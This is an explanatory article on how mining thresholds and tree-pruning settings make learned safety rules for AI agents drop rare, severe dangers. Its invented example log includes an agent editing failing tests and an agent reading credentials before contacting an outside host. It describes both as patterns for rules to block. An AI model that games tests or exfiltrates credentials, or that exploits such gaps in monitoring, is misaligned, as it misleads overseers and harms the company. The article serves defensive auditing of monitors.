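# Support and confidence thresholds in mined safety rules: which rare dangers they drop, and how to justify and audit them

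## What a mined safety rule is, and what support and confidence measure

A mined safety rule is an instruction of the form "if this pattern appears, block or flag" that a learning procedure has extracted from records of a system's past behaviour. The practice is older than today's AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *VEPA* (2026), a proposal for learning agent rules, notes that researchers had already mined execution logs for access-control rules, which specify who may use which resource.

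A rule set learned in this way covers only some of the dangers in its log. The learner discards any candidate rule that rests on too few cases or is right too seldom. Somebody chose the thresholds for both, perhaps by leaving the defaults in place. A harm whose rule falls below either threshold goes unguarded, however severe it is, so the choice of thresholds needs to be justified.

### Traces, patterns and rules

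Safety rules are mined from a log of traces, each of which records the sequence of actions and results in one session of a system. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), whose system *AutoSpec* revises safety rules for AI agents, label each trace as a whole "safe" or "unsafe", because a reviewer can often see that a session ended badly without being able to identify the step that caused the harm.

A pattern is a combination of observable conditions that may hold in a trace. It can be a single action, such as deleting a file in the wrong place, or several actions in order. Actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in sequence. Ma and colleagues observe that reading credentials is harmless and calling an outside service is routine, but doing one after the other may amount to data theft. A rule fires on a trace when its pattern holds there.

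A rule set can make two kinds of error. A missed harm, or false negative, is a harmful trace on which no rule fires. A wrong block, or false positive, is a harmless trace that a rule stops. Removing a rule can only add missed harms and remove wrong blocks, so setting a threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

### An invented log

The example uses an invented log of 200,000 sessions in which an AI agent works on a company's computers. Reviewers labelled 400 of the sessions harmful. The learner evaluates three patterns, and no session shows more than one of them.

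The agent deleted a file outside its working folder in 2,000 sessions, 300 of which were harmful. It edited a failing test (code that checks whether a program works) in 5,000 sessions, 90 of which were harmful. It read stored credentials and then contacted an outside host in 8 sessions, 6 of which were harmful. The remaining 4 harmful sessions fit no pattern.

The harms differ in severity, which is how bad one occurrence is, regardless of how often it happens. Each credential harm counts as 10,000 units, and every other harm counts as 1. A wrong block counts as 0.2 units because it delays legitimate work. The unit is arbitrary, so only the ratios matter.

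### The four measures

Support is the number of traces that contain both the pattern and harm, which is 300 for file deletion. Dividing by the 200,000 traces in the log gives support as a share, 0.15%. Confidence is the share of traces containing the pattern that were harmful, here 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. It estimates the probability of harm given that the pattern appears.

Lift compares confidence with the base rate, which is the share of all traces that were harmful. In the example log, the base rate is 400 out of 200,000, or 0.2%. Lift is confidence divided by the base rate, and for file deletion it is 75. A lift of 1 means that harm is as common among traces with the pattern as in the whole log, so the pattern carries no information about harm. Harm is more common among traces with the pattern when lift is above 1 and less common when it is below 1.

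With N for the number of traces in the log and n(...) for the number that meet a description:

- support = n(pattern and harm) / N
- confidence = n(pattern and harm) / n(pattern)
- base rate = n(harm) / N
- lift = confidence / base rate

| Pattern | Traces with the pattern | Support (count) | Support (share) | Confidence | Lift | Harmless traces a rule would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion outside the working folder | 2,000 | 300 | 0.15% | 15% | 75 | 1,700 |
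| Editing a failing test | 5,000 | 90 | 0.045% | 1.8% | 9 | 4,910 |
| Reading stored credentials, then contacting an outside host | 8 | 6 | 0.003% | 75% | 375 | 2 |

The four harmful sessions that match none of the three patterns have no row. No rule built from these patterns could fire on them, so they remain missed harms at any threshold.

Support and confidence rank the patterns differently. File deletion has the highest support, fifty times that of the credential pattern, which has the lowest. But the credential pattern has by far the highest confidence. This difference isn't peculiar to the example, because the two measures are used to answer different practical questions.

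Dividing a rule's support count by the 400 harmful traces gives the share of recorded harms the rule would have caught: 75% for file deletion, 22.5% for test editing, and 1.5% for the credential pattern. Ranking rules by support therefore shows which would have stopped the most harms, which is useful to know, but it counts every harm equally. Confidence reflects how many harmless sessions a rule stops for each harmful one. At 15% confidence, the rule against file deletion stops 17 harmless sessions for every 3 harmful ones. The rule against editing failing tests stops about 55 harmless sessions for each harmful one, and the credential rule stops one harmless session for every three harmful ones.

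### How confidence can mislead

A rule can have high confidence even if its condition adds no danger, when the outcome is common anyway. *Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997) gives the standard example. In a hypothetical grocery, 25% of customers buy tea and 20% buy both tea and coffee, so the rule "tea, therefore coffee" has a confidence of 80%. But 90% of all customers buy coffee, so tea buyers are less likely than others to buy it, and the lift is 0.89.

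Safety logs usually have the opposite problem, because harm is rare. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* gives a similar example. Of 1,000 people, 200 drink tea, and half of those use honey in their drinks, so the rule that tea drinkers use honey has a confidence of 50%. A cutoff of 70% would discard it. Yet only 12% of the whole group use honey, and only 2.5% of those who don't drink tea, so the discarded rule described a strong connection, with a lift above 4. The test-editing rule in the example log is similar. Its confidence is only 1.8%, but that is nine times the base rate. Lift can't determine whether that increase justifies 4,910 wrong blocks.

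Confidence also depends on which traces the log keeps. Suppose an engineer saves storage by keeping every harmful trace but only one in ten harmless ones. File deletion now appears in 300 harmful and 170 harmless traces, so its confidence rises from 15% to 64% although the agent behaves exactly as before. To interpret a confidence threshold, readers therefore need to know whether the log is a full record or a selection. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of harm with the pattern by the odds of harm without it, does not change under this kind of thinning. It is about 349 for file deletion in both versions of the log. Of the measures that *Association Analysis* compares, only the odds ratio stays the same in this way, and the chapter reports that medical researchers prefer it for that reason.

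None of these figures shows that an action causes harm. For example, agents may edit failing tests most often in projects that are already in trouble, in which case blocking the edit would not reduce the harm.

"Support" counts different things in neighbouring fields. Process miners, who reconstruct business procedures from event logs, write rules that describe proper conduct, so for them support counts the traces that comply. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a log of five insurance-style claims and the rule that nobody may cancel an application before someone has created it. Three traces contain a cancellation and two of those comply, so the rule has a support of 2/5 and a confidence of 2/3. For a safety rule as defined here, support counts the harmful traces. A tool that counted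 every trace with the pattern, harmful or not, would give the credential pattern a support of 8 instead of 6, which could determine whether the rule is kept if the threshold is close to those values.

### Rules from decision trees

A learner can also derive its rules from a decision tree, a branching series of questions about a trace. Every trace starts at the first question, called the root. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, an end point that the learner has labeled, for example as "harmful" or "harmless". The learner chooses questions that separate harmful from harmless traces as cleanly as it can.

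For the example log, a tree might first split the traces by whether the session deleted a file outside the working folder. The 2,000 traces with such a deletion go to one leaf. The other 198,000 are split by whether the session read stored credentials and then contacted an outside host, and the 8 that did go to their own leaf. Each path from root to leaf can be read as a rule, with the result of each split as a condition. The path to the 8-trace leaf gives the rule "if the session deleted no file outside the working folder, and it read stored credentials and then contacted an outside host, block." This leaf has a support of 6 and a confidence of 75%, the same figures as in the table. Every trace lands in exactly one leaf, whereas separately mined rules may overlap, and this difference matters for rare harms.

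### A measure made for shops

Support and confidence owe their present form largely to retail. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, started from a supermarket whose managers must decide what to put on sale, how to design coupons and where to shelve goods. Bar codes had recently made it possible to store the contents of each purchase, and the researchers wanted to find every rule in these records of the kind "90% of the purchases that include bread and butter also include milk". They called these association rules and had the user set a minimum support and a minimum confidence.

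Their trial used 46,873 transactions from a large retailer, sorted by department, with a minimum support of 1% and a minimum confidence of 50%. A combination of departments therefore had to appear in about 469 transactions to be reported. One rule found that 98.8% of customers who bought tyres also bought automotive services, a combination present in 5.79% of all transactions. The least common combination on their list, home laundry appliances and maintenance agreements, appeared in 1.25% of transactions.

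Agrawal and colleagues gave two reasons for a minimum support. One was statistical significance, since a combination seen only a few times may be a coincidence. That reason also applies to safety, though how far depends on what a few cases can prove. The other was "business reasons", meaning that a rule with little support is not worth considering, or is at least less preferred and "may be considered later". Brin and colleagues explained that high confidence means a marketing campaign would work often enough, and high support means the products sell in sufficient volume to justify paying for it.

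The business reason for ignoring rare combinations does not apply to safety. A shop that ignores one misses a small promotion it can reconsider next season, but an operator who postpones dealing with a rare danger leaves it unguarded in the meantime.

Harm is also a much rarer outcome than buying milk. Since support counts traces that contain both the pattern and harm, no safety rule can have a support share above the base rate of harm, which is 0.2% in the example log. Every rule mined from the retailer's data had at least six times that support. A support threshold that is modest for groceries may therefore exclude every safety rule, and the software won't warn someone who borrows the usual retail figure.

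Retail rules and safety rules also differ in purpose. Agrawal and colleagues said that their rules were not classification rules, which sort cases into classes fixed in advance. For those, they referred readers to earlier work, including two classics on decision trees, *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, and Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986). A safety rule does sort cases, into "harmful" and "harmless". The retail method can produce such a rule because it lets a user fix the right-hand side; one of the sample queries asks for all rules that end in Diet Coke. A safety miner runs the same query with "harmful" on the right-hand side. This returns a list of things that often accompany harm, which is narrower than what a safety engineer needs. Brin and colleagues mention fire inspectors, who would like to know which kinds of wiring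 go with *fewer* fires, which a search for frequent combinations does not look for.

*Association Analysis* warns that even in retail, a high support threshold easily rejects patterns that retailers care about, such as those in purchases of jewellery and other expensive goods, because customers seldom buy these items. A retailer can look up prices, but a log of traces labelled only "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't record how severe each harm was, and none of the four measures has a term for severity. In the example log, the six credential sessions account for 60,000 of the 60,394 units of harm, but every figure in the table would be the same if each session had caused only one unit.

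## How support and confidence thresholds remove a rule

Algorithms for mining association rules typically apply the support threshold before they calculate confidence, so they discard patterns that are too rare, no matter how reliably those patterns predict harm. A clear example is Apriori, which Agrawal and Srikant introduced in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (1994) for records of shop purchases.

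### The Apriori algorithm

An exhaustive search would have to count every combination of conditions. Agrawal and Srikant's test data had 1,000 products, which can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Apriori skips most of this counting because it builds larger combinations only from smaller ones that were frequent enough. Applied to traces, it works as follows:

1. Count the traces that meet each single condition, and discard every condition below minimum support.
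2. Join the surviving conditions into pairs, count the traces that meet both conditions, and discard every pair below minimum support.
3. Join the surviving pairs into triples. Discard any triple that contains a discarded pair, without counting it. Count the rest and discard those below minimum support.
4. Continue with larger combinations until none survives.
5. Turn the survivors into rules, calculate each rule's confidence, and discard the rules below minimum confidence.

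Agrawal and Srikant use five items, numbered 1 to 5, to show how a candidate can be discarded without being counted. Suppose the frequent triples are 123, 124, 134, 135 and 234. Joining them gives two candidates with four items, 1234 and 1345. But 1345 contains 145, which isn't among the frequent triples, so only 1234 needs counting.

This shortcut is valid because every trace that meets conditions A and B also meets A, so n(A and B) is at most n(A). If A alone is below minimum support, so is every combination that includes A. Apriori therefore finds every combination that meets the threshold while counting only a few of the possible combinations.

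Liu, Hsu and Ma note in *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports* (1999) that confidence lacks this property, which computer scientists call downward closure. Adding a condition can raise or lower confidence. A learner can't discard a condition just because it seldom leads to harm on its own, since it might be very dangerous in combination with another. The learner therefore applies the support threshold first, because only support can safely narrow the search.

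### The example log under both thresholds

Running Apriori on the example log requires counts for each action in the credential pattern. Suppose 4,000 sessions read stored credentials and 30,000 contacted an outside host, but only 8 did both. Outside those 8, no session with either action was harmful or included a file deletion or a test edit. The learner treats the label "harmful" as a fifth condition. Minimum support is 50 sessions and minimum confidence is 10%.

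All five conditions survive the first pass, since even the rarest, "harmful", holds in 400 sessions. The second pass counts ten pairs:

| Pair | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| File deletion and harm | 300 | Kept |
| Test editing and harm | 90 | Kept |
| Reading credentials and contacting a host | 8 | Discarded |
| Reading credentials and harm | 6 | Discarded |
| Contacting a host and harm | 6 | Discarded |
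| Each of the other five pairs | 0 | Discarded |

The credential rule depends on the triple of reading credentials, contacting a host, and harm. Apriori never forms this triple because it has already discarded the pairs needed to build it, so it never counts the six sessions that meet all three conditions or calculates the rule's confidence of 75%. Looking at each action separately doesn't reveal the danger either, since 0.15% of the sessions that read credentials and 0.02% of those that contacted a host were harmful, both below the base rate of 0.2%.

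The output contains only the rules that pass both thresholds, so an analyst can't distinguish the credential pattern from one that never occurred. An engineer could have the software save the combinations it counts and rejects, but that list would not include the triple, which the software never counted.

Of the two rules that reach the confidence test, file deletion passes with 15% and test editing fails with 1.8%. The one remaining rule covers 300 of the 400 harmful sessions, but those sessions account for only 300 of the 60,394 units of harm in the log, or 0.5%.

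Someone worried about wrong blocks might now raise minimum confidence to 70%. That removes the file-deletion rule, and no rule is left. The credential rule would have met the new standard, but it failed on support before the learner could apply it. Other pairs of thresholds give very different rule sets from the same log:

| Minimum support | Minimum confidence | Rules kept | Harmful sessions covered (of 400) | Units of harm covered (of 60,394) |
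|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | File deletion, test editing | 390 | 390 |
| 50 | 10% | File deletion | 300 | 300 |
| 50 | 70% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1% | All three | 396 | 60,390 |
| 5 | 10% | File deletion, credentials | 306 | 60,300 |
| 5 | 70% | Credentials | 6 | 60,000 |

The two thresholds can together remove a danger that neither would remove alone. Suppose 50 of the test-editing sessions changed tests of payment code, and 45 of those were harmful. A rule against editing payment tests would have a confidence of 90%, but its support of 45 is too low. The broader rule against editing any failing test has enough support, but its confidence is too low. Narrowing the rule to raise its confidence also lowers its support, and here no version meets both thresholds.

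### The rare item problem

Lowering minimum support to 5 would keep the credential rule, but with a realistic number of conditions, a low threshold admits far more combinations than anyone can review. The table doesn't show this problem because it has only three patterns.

Liu and colleagues call this dilemma the rare item problem, a term they credit to a 1998 tutorial by the computer scientist Heikki Mannila. In their example, supermarket customers seldom buy food processors or cooking pans. To discover that people who buy a food processor often buy a pan too, the analyst might have to set minimum support at 0.5%. But at that level the software also reports that 0.5% of customers buy bread, cheese, milk and beer together. Customers buy each of these products so often that some will buy all four together by chance, and the same happens with many other groups of common products.

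A safety log that records many conditions produces even more candidate rules. A session that meets 20 conditions contains 1,048,575 different combinations of them. With a minimum support of 1, a single harmful session would make every one of these combinations a candidate rule. Almost all of these rules would be coincidences, yet any whose combination occurred in no other session would have a confidence of 100%.

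Mining also takes longer at low thresholds. On one of Agrawal and Srikant's artificial datasets, with 100,000 transactions, Apriori took 4.4 seconds at a minimum support of 2% and 15.3 seconds at 0.5%. An older algorithm, SETM, went from 74 seconds to more than half an hour. Computers are much faster now, so running time is a weaker reason for a high threshold than it was in 1994. It is weaker still for safety rules, because a learner can restrict its search to combinations that occur in the few harmful traces. But the time people need to review the results hasn't shrunk in the same way.

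Liu and colleagues describe two workarounds that analysts were already using. Some split the data by how common the items were and mined each part with its own threshold, which made it hard to find rules that link rare items to common ones. Others merged related rare items into a broader category, which hid the individual items. Liu and colleagues' method lets the user set a separate minimum support for each item.

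The credential pattern is a harder case than the food processor because reading credentials and contacting a host are both common, and only the combination is rare. An engineer who looked through a list of rare single actions to decide which need special treatment would find neither of them.

### Counts and percentages

Minimum support can be an absolute number of traces or a share of the log. In the example log, 50 sessions and 0.025% are the same threshold. They come apart as the log grows. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, the requirements change like this:

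| Sessions in the log | Harmful credential sessions | Required by a fixed count | Required by a fixed percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 million | 60 | 50 | 500 |
| 20 million | 600 | 50 | 5,000 |

With a fixed percentage threshold, the number of cases a rule needs grows with the log. At 2 million sessions, the threshold removes a pattern that has caused 499 harms, and at 20 million it removes one that has caused 4,999. The credential rule never passes, because its share stays at 0.003% however many incidents accumulate. It would pass a fixed count threshold by the time the log reaches 2 million sessions, when it has 60 incidents.

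Fixed counts have the opposite weakness, because more coincidental patterns pass as the log grows. Suppose a condition is unrelated to harm, so 0.2% of the sessions that meet it are harmful, the same rate as in the whole log. It reaches a support of 50 once 25,000 sessions meet it. That is one session in eight in the original log but only one in 800 in a log of 20 million. The confidence threshold then has to remove these patterns, which a minimum of 10% would do.

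A minimum count also becomes stricter if an engineer divides the log. Suppose the company mines each quarter separately and the harms are spread evenly across quarters. File deletion has a support of 75 per quarter and still passes, but test editing falls to about 22, so it now fails on support as well as confidence. A threshold of 50 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period and number of sessions it applies to.

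Session length also affects how many combinations pass a percentage threshold. Agrawal and Srikant stated most of their thresholds as percentages, but they used counts when they tested the effect of longer transactions. A longer shopping list contains more combinations, so many more would have passed at a fixed percentage. More combinations would also pass in an agent's log if its tasks became longer, even if no action became more dangerous.

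### Programming rules in Linux

Software engineers ran into these problems when they mined rules from source code. Li and Zhou's *PR-Miner* (2005) looked for programming rules that nobody had written down, such as "code that takes a lock must also release it". It treated each function, a named block of code, as a shopping basket containing the other functions it calls and the variables it uses. It flagged code that broke a rule as a possible bug. By default, it kept a rule only if at least 15 functions followed it and they made up at least 90% of the functions the rule applied to. Support here counts examples that follow the rule, as it does in process mining.

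One rule was that code for a storage device in Linux should reserve memory for the device, register it and then scan it. Li and Zhou found 29 functions that did the first two steps, and 27 of them also did the third, which gave the rule a confidence of 93.1%. In the other two functions, the missing scan was a bug. PR-Miner evaluated a broader rule as well, that any code registering a device should also reserve memory for it and scan it. This rule's confidence was 27 out of 37, or 72.9%, so PR-Miner dropped it.

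PR-Miner kept the first of these rules only because the mistake was rare. If two more functions had omitted the scan, confidence would have been 27 out of 31, or 87%, and PR-Miner would have reported none of the four bugs. Li and Zhou acknowledged that when programmers copy faulty code into many places, the violations become so numerous that the tool will probably miss them.

PR-Miner extracted 32,283 rules from Linux. Li and Zhou inspected the 60 highest-ranked violations and found 16 bugs, 24 false alarms, and 20 violations that weren't bugs but helped to document how to use the code. They used the same default thresholds for the web server Apache, which has 1,912 functions compared with 73,607 in Linux. The minimum support of 15 functions is 0.02% of the functions in Linux but 0.8% of those in Apache, so it was almost 40 times as strict for Apache in relative terms. PR-Miner found 283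 rules and one bug in Apache.

Saha, Lozi and colleagues (2013) later estimated in *Hector* how much such thresholds miss. They studied error-handling code that fails to release a resource, such as memory or a lock. Their tool, Hector, compares the error-handling passages within one function. If one passage releases a resource and a similar one doesn't, Hector reports the difference, however rare that resource is elsewhere. In Linux and five other projects, it found 371 real faults and raised 113 false alarms.

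The faults involved 150 pairs of operations that acquire and release a resource. Only 7 of these pairs met PR-Miner's default thresholds, and they accounted for 23 faults. The thresholds would have hidden the other 94% of the faults. The confidence threshold would have hidden more than the support threshold, since 86% of the faults involved pairs with less than 90% confidence, while 52% involved pairs with a support below 15. Even the best-known pair in Linux, which reserves and frees ordinary memory, had a confidence of only 59%, because many functions that reserve memory have no reason to free it. Saha and colleagues found 28 faults in the use of this pair.

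But none of the 113 false alarms involved a pair that met the thresholds, so an engineer who applied them would have seen 23 real faults and no false ones. Saha and colleagues warn that a miner that simply lowered its thresholds could produce many more false alarms. Hector avoided most of these by using different evidence.

The 94% is an estimate for one kind of fault. Saha and colleagues didn't have access to PR-Miner, so they applied its thresholds to faults that Hector had found, and PR-Miner also looks for rules with more than two elements. But they suggest that the hidden faults include some of the worst, because forgetting a specialised operation, such as removing a device from the system's register, can crash the machine, whereas forgetting to free ordinary memory usually wastes a few bytes. They exploited one fault, involving a rarely used release function, with a nine-line program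 that filled almost all of a test computer's 2 GB of memory in under a minute.

In *Mining Long Tail Bugs*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched a recent version of Linux for violations of infrequent patterns and found 42 previously unknown bugs, of which developers have confirmed 27. They also ran into the rare item problem. Infrequent patterns far outnumbered frequent ones, so they had to rank and filter the results and then have a language model review the top ones.

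Errors in the data affect rare rules most. Bian, Liang and colleagues, who built the code-mining tool AntMiner, observe that noise in source code distorts both support and confidence, so miners overlook many interesting rules. In the example log, a reviewer might mistakenly label one harmful credential session "harmless". The credential rule's support would then drop from 6 to 5 and its confidence from 75% to 62.5%, below a minimum of 70%. One such mistake would lower the file-deletion rule's confidence only from 15% to 14.95%.

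### Sparse access logs

Confidence can also be too high. For access rules this is the more dangerous error, because the rules permit actions and one that is too broad lets in people who should stay out. Organisations mine these rules from logs of who asked to use which resource and whether the system allowed it. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) covers rules for attribute-based access control (ABAC), which grants access according to attributes such as a person's job or department. A log is sparse if it contains only a small share of the possible requests.

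Suppose a hospital's log contains 1,000 requests to read patient records. Doctors made 980 of them, and the system allowed them all. Receptionists made the other 20, and the system allowed 2. The rule "staff may read patient records" has a confidence of 98.2% (982 of 1,000) and would pass almost any confidence threshold. But it would open the records to every receptionist, even though the system refused 90% of their requests.

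The confidence is misleading because it weights each group by how often its members asked. Receptionists may seldom ask because they expect a refusal, so the log may contain little evidence against the broad rule. The number of requests also doesn't show how many people the rule would let in. A hospital with 50 doctors and 200 receptionists would give access mostly to people it meant to exclude. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the proportions would stay the same.

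A miner can detect the problem by calculating confidence separately for each group that made enough requests. In this log, confidence is 100% for doctors and 10% for receptionists, so the narrower rule "doctors may read patient records" is better. But if the minimum is 50 requests, the receptionists made too few to be checked separately, and the broad rule passes again. Cotrini's doctoral thesis presents Rhapsody, an algorithm that finds exactly the rules that are significant, reliable and succinct. The thesis also shows that the other algorithms for mining ABAC rules don't guarantee this.

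## How growing and pruning a decision tree removes rare branches

Decision trees can lose a rare danger even if nobody sets a minimum support, because the settings that stop a tree from growing or cut it back afterwards also act as thresholds. Engineers have good reason to use these settings. Without any limit, a learner keeps splitting until it has fitted chance patterns in its training data, and the resulting tree predicts new cases badly. But the settings also remove small branches that describe real dangers.

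### Stopping rules

A tree learner chooses the split that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are in a group of traces. For two labels, a common measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of harmful traces in the group. It is 0 if all traces have the same label and 0.5 if half are harmful. The learner weights each group's impurity by the group's share of the log, so separating out 8 sessions in 200,000 reduces the total impurity only slightly, however dangerous those 8 are.

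Suppose the learner can treat each of the three patterns in the example log as a single yes/no condition. It splits first on file deletion, which reduces impurity by 0.00044, then on the credential pattern, which reduces it by 0.000045, and then on test editing. Common settings change this tree as follows:

| Setting | Value | Splits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sessions in a leaf | 5 | File deletion, credentials, test editing |
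| Minimum sessions in a leaf | 10 | File deletion, test editing |
| Maximum depth | 1 | File deletion |
| Maximum number of leaves | 2 | File deletion |
| Minimum reduction in impurity | 0.0001 | File deletion |
| Impurity a group needs before the learner splits it | 0.01 | None |

The last setting prevents every split because only 0.2% of the sessions are harmful. The whole log therefore has an impurity of 0.004, which is already low enough for the learner to stop.

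scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to tree learning in a popular Python library, suggests starting with a minimum leaf size of 5 and a maximum depth of 3. Both values would keep the credential split here, but the example has only three patterns. In a log with dozens of conditions, more common patterns could use up the three levels.

A minimum leaf size counts all the traces in a leaf, harmful or not, so the credential leaf's size is 8, although its support is 6. An engineer can also set the minimum as a percentage, as with minimum support, and the number of sessions it requires then grows with the log.

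Scikit-learn's minimum leaf size ignores training weights, so a minimum of 10 would exclude the credential leaf even if an engineer gave severe harms more weight. The library also has a setting for the minimum share of total weight in a leaf. If each session is weighted by how bad it would be to misjudge it, the credential leaf holds 60% of the total weight and easily meets that minimum.

The credential pattern is harder to find if the learner's only features are the single actions, reading credentials and contacting a host. The learner then has to split on one action before it can combine the two, and splitting on reading credentials reduces impurity by only 0.00000004. Any minimum reduction above that stops the learner before it can make the second split, which would isolate the dangerous combination. Pruning a fully grown tree has an advantage because it can evaluate the two splits together.

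### Cost-complexity pruning

The best-known way to cut back a grown tree is cost-complexity pruning, which Breiman and colleagues described in *Classification and Regression Trees*. From all the trees that result from cutting branches off the full one, it selects the tree with the lowest value of:

error rate + α × number of leaves

The error rate is the share of traces the tree labels wrongly, and α is a penalty per leaf. Pruning keeps a branch only if the branch reduces the error rate by more than α for each leaf it adds. OpenML, a public archive of machine-learning experiments, lists the Python library's default as α = 0, which means no pruning.

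Suppose a tree's only split is on the credential pattern. Without the split, the tree is a single leaf labelled "harmless", which misclassifies the 6 harmful credential sessions. With it, the 8 credential sessions have their own leaf, labelled "harmful", which misclassifies only the 2 harmless ones. The split adds one leaf and prevents 4 errors in 200,000 sessions, which lowers the error rate by 0.00002. Pruning removes the split once α exceeds that amount.

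The result is very different if the formula weights each error by its harm. Without the split, the credential sessions cause 60,000 units of missed harm. With it, they cause 0.4 units, from two wrong blocks. The split reduces harm by about 0.3 units per session, so pruning keeps it until α exceeds 0.3. The two values of α are in different units, but the shares are comparable. The split removes 1% of the tree's errors and 99% of the harm from them.

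scikit-learn uses weighted impurity in place of the error rate, which puts the cutoff for this split at about 0.000045. An engineer who copies a value of α from a textbook example may therefore prune more or less than intended.

scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* shows how to choose α by comparing scores on data held back from training. This seems more objective than picking a number, but a rare pattern hardly affects the score. If the engineer holds back a fifth of the example log, those 40,000 sessions will contain one or two credential sessions on average. Removing the split would lower accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points.

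### Majority labels

The file-deletion rule disappears for a different reason. Of the 2,000 sessions in its leaf, 300 are harmful. Most are harmless, so the tree labels the leaf "harmless", and it yields no rule. Although this split reduced impurity more than any other, it doesn't reduce errors, because the tree predicts "harmless" on both sides.

Many tools also merge neighbouring leaves that have the same label. Once pruning has removed the credential split, this step removes the file-deletion split too. The tree shrinks to one leaf that labels every session harmless, so it blocks nothing even though it is 99.8% accurate.

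The useless split can also cause pruning to remove a useful split beneath it. In the tree that splits on file deletion first and the credential pattern second, the two splits together add two leaves but still prevent only 4 errors. Pruning therefore removes both once α exceeds 0.00001, half the earlier value.

To keep rules like the one for file deletion, an engineer can ignore the majority label and block whenever the share of harmful sessions in a leaf exceeds a lower threshold, such as 10%. This is justified only if the harm prevented outweighs the wrong blocks. In the example it doesn't, because blocking these deletions would prevent 300 units of harm and cause 340 units of wrong blocks. If each harm counted as 2 units, blocking would be justified, but the majority label would still be "harmless".

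scikit-learn's guide recommends balancing the labels before training, for example by weighting the sessions so that the harmful and harmless ones have the same total weight. Each harmful session then counts as much as 499 harmless ones, and all three patterns get leaves labelled "harmful". But balancing treats every harm as equally bad. The credential split saves errors worth 0.75% of the total weight, compared with 37% for file deletion, so it is still the first that pruning removes as α rises.

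### Pruning by visit count

Decision trees can also control a system directly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each state of the system to earn as much reward as possible. The result, called a policy, is usually a neural network that people can't read, so researchers train a decision tree to imitate it, with actions instead of labels at the leaves. These trees can have hundreds of leaves, and pruning makes them easier to read.

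Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with the nodes that the policy uses least. They assume that nodes which matter more for performance get more visits. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the policy and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the pruned policy and measure its average reward.
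4. If the reward is high enough, accept the cut and merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action. If not, try each half of the batch separately.
5. Repeat until no further cut is acceptable.

The minimum reward combines a limit on the loss at each step with a limit on the total loss. Ringer and Tokic's formula enforces both limits, but their pseudocode takes the lower of the two, so a series of small losses could carry the reward below the overall minimum. Anyone reusing the method would need to check which version the software follows.

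One of their tests was LunarLanderContinuous, a simulated spacecraft landing. These are some of the steps they report:

| Leaves | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ±95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ±125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ±164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ±91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ±157.2 |
| 30 | 182.1 | ±135.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves has 3% of the original leaves, which makes it much easier to read, and keeps 87% of the reward. The method also did better than limiting depth or impurity in most of the test environments.

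Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for a high reward, so they check the reward after each cut. This check protects nodes whose removal visibly lowers the average reward. A cut that causes a rare disaster can still pass, because the test runs may never reach the missing branch. In the example log, a test of 1,000 sessions has a 96% chance of containing no credential session, so removing the credential leaf would usually leave the test result unchanged.

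Even a disaster that occurs in testing may barely change the average score. Suppose a cut causes one extra crash in every 1,000 landings, and each crash lowers that landing's score by 500 points. The average falls by 0.5 points. In the results above, pruning from 32 leaves to 31 lowered the average by 38 points, and pruning from 31 to 30 raised it by 14. A drop of 0.5 would be undetectable among changes that large, and even a 1% tolerance would permit it.

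The reward may also leave out the harm. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a taxi policy that is rewarded for delivering passengers but not penalized for collisions. They pruned neural-network policies and measured safety directly with a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a mathematical model of the system. In a collision-avoidance task, cutting off one input lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 68% to 25%. In a taxi task, cutting off the passenger's horizontal position did not change the probability of completing two jobs. The calculation covers rare sequences of events that test runs would probably miss, but it requires a model of the system, which a log alone doesn't provide.

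### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Another approach is to make the learner pay more attention to states where a wrong action would be costly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method of this kind called VIPER. It builds on an imitation method named DAgger, which lets the tree act, records the states it reaches, labels them with the action the neural network would have taken, and retrains the tree on all the data so far. DAgger counts every disagreement with the network equally. VIPER instead samples each state in proportion to this weight:

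weight of a state = V(state) − lowest Q(state, action)

V is the total future reward the network predicts if it follows its own policy, and Q is the total it predicts if it takes a given action first. The weight is therefore the predicted loss from taking the worst action. It is near zero where all actions lead to similar results and large where a single mistake would be disastrous.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem that shows why this matters. When the task lasts 300 steps, one policy disagrees with the ideal policy in only 1 step but loses the entire reward because of it. Another disagrees in 299 steps and still gets almost the maximum reward. Counting disagreements therefore ranks the first policy far above the second. They also proved that, for a tree accurate in such critical states, the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas the earlier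 bound for DAgger grows with the square of the length.

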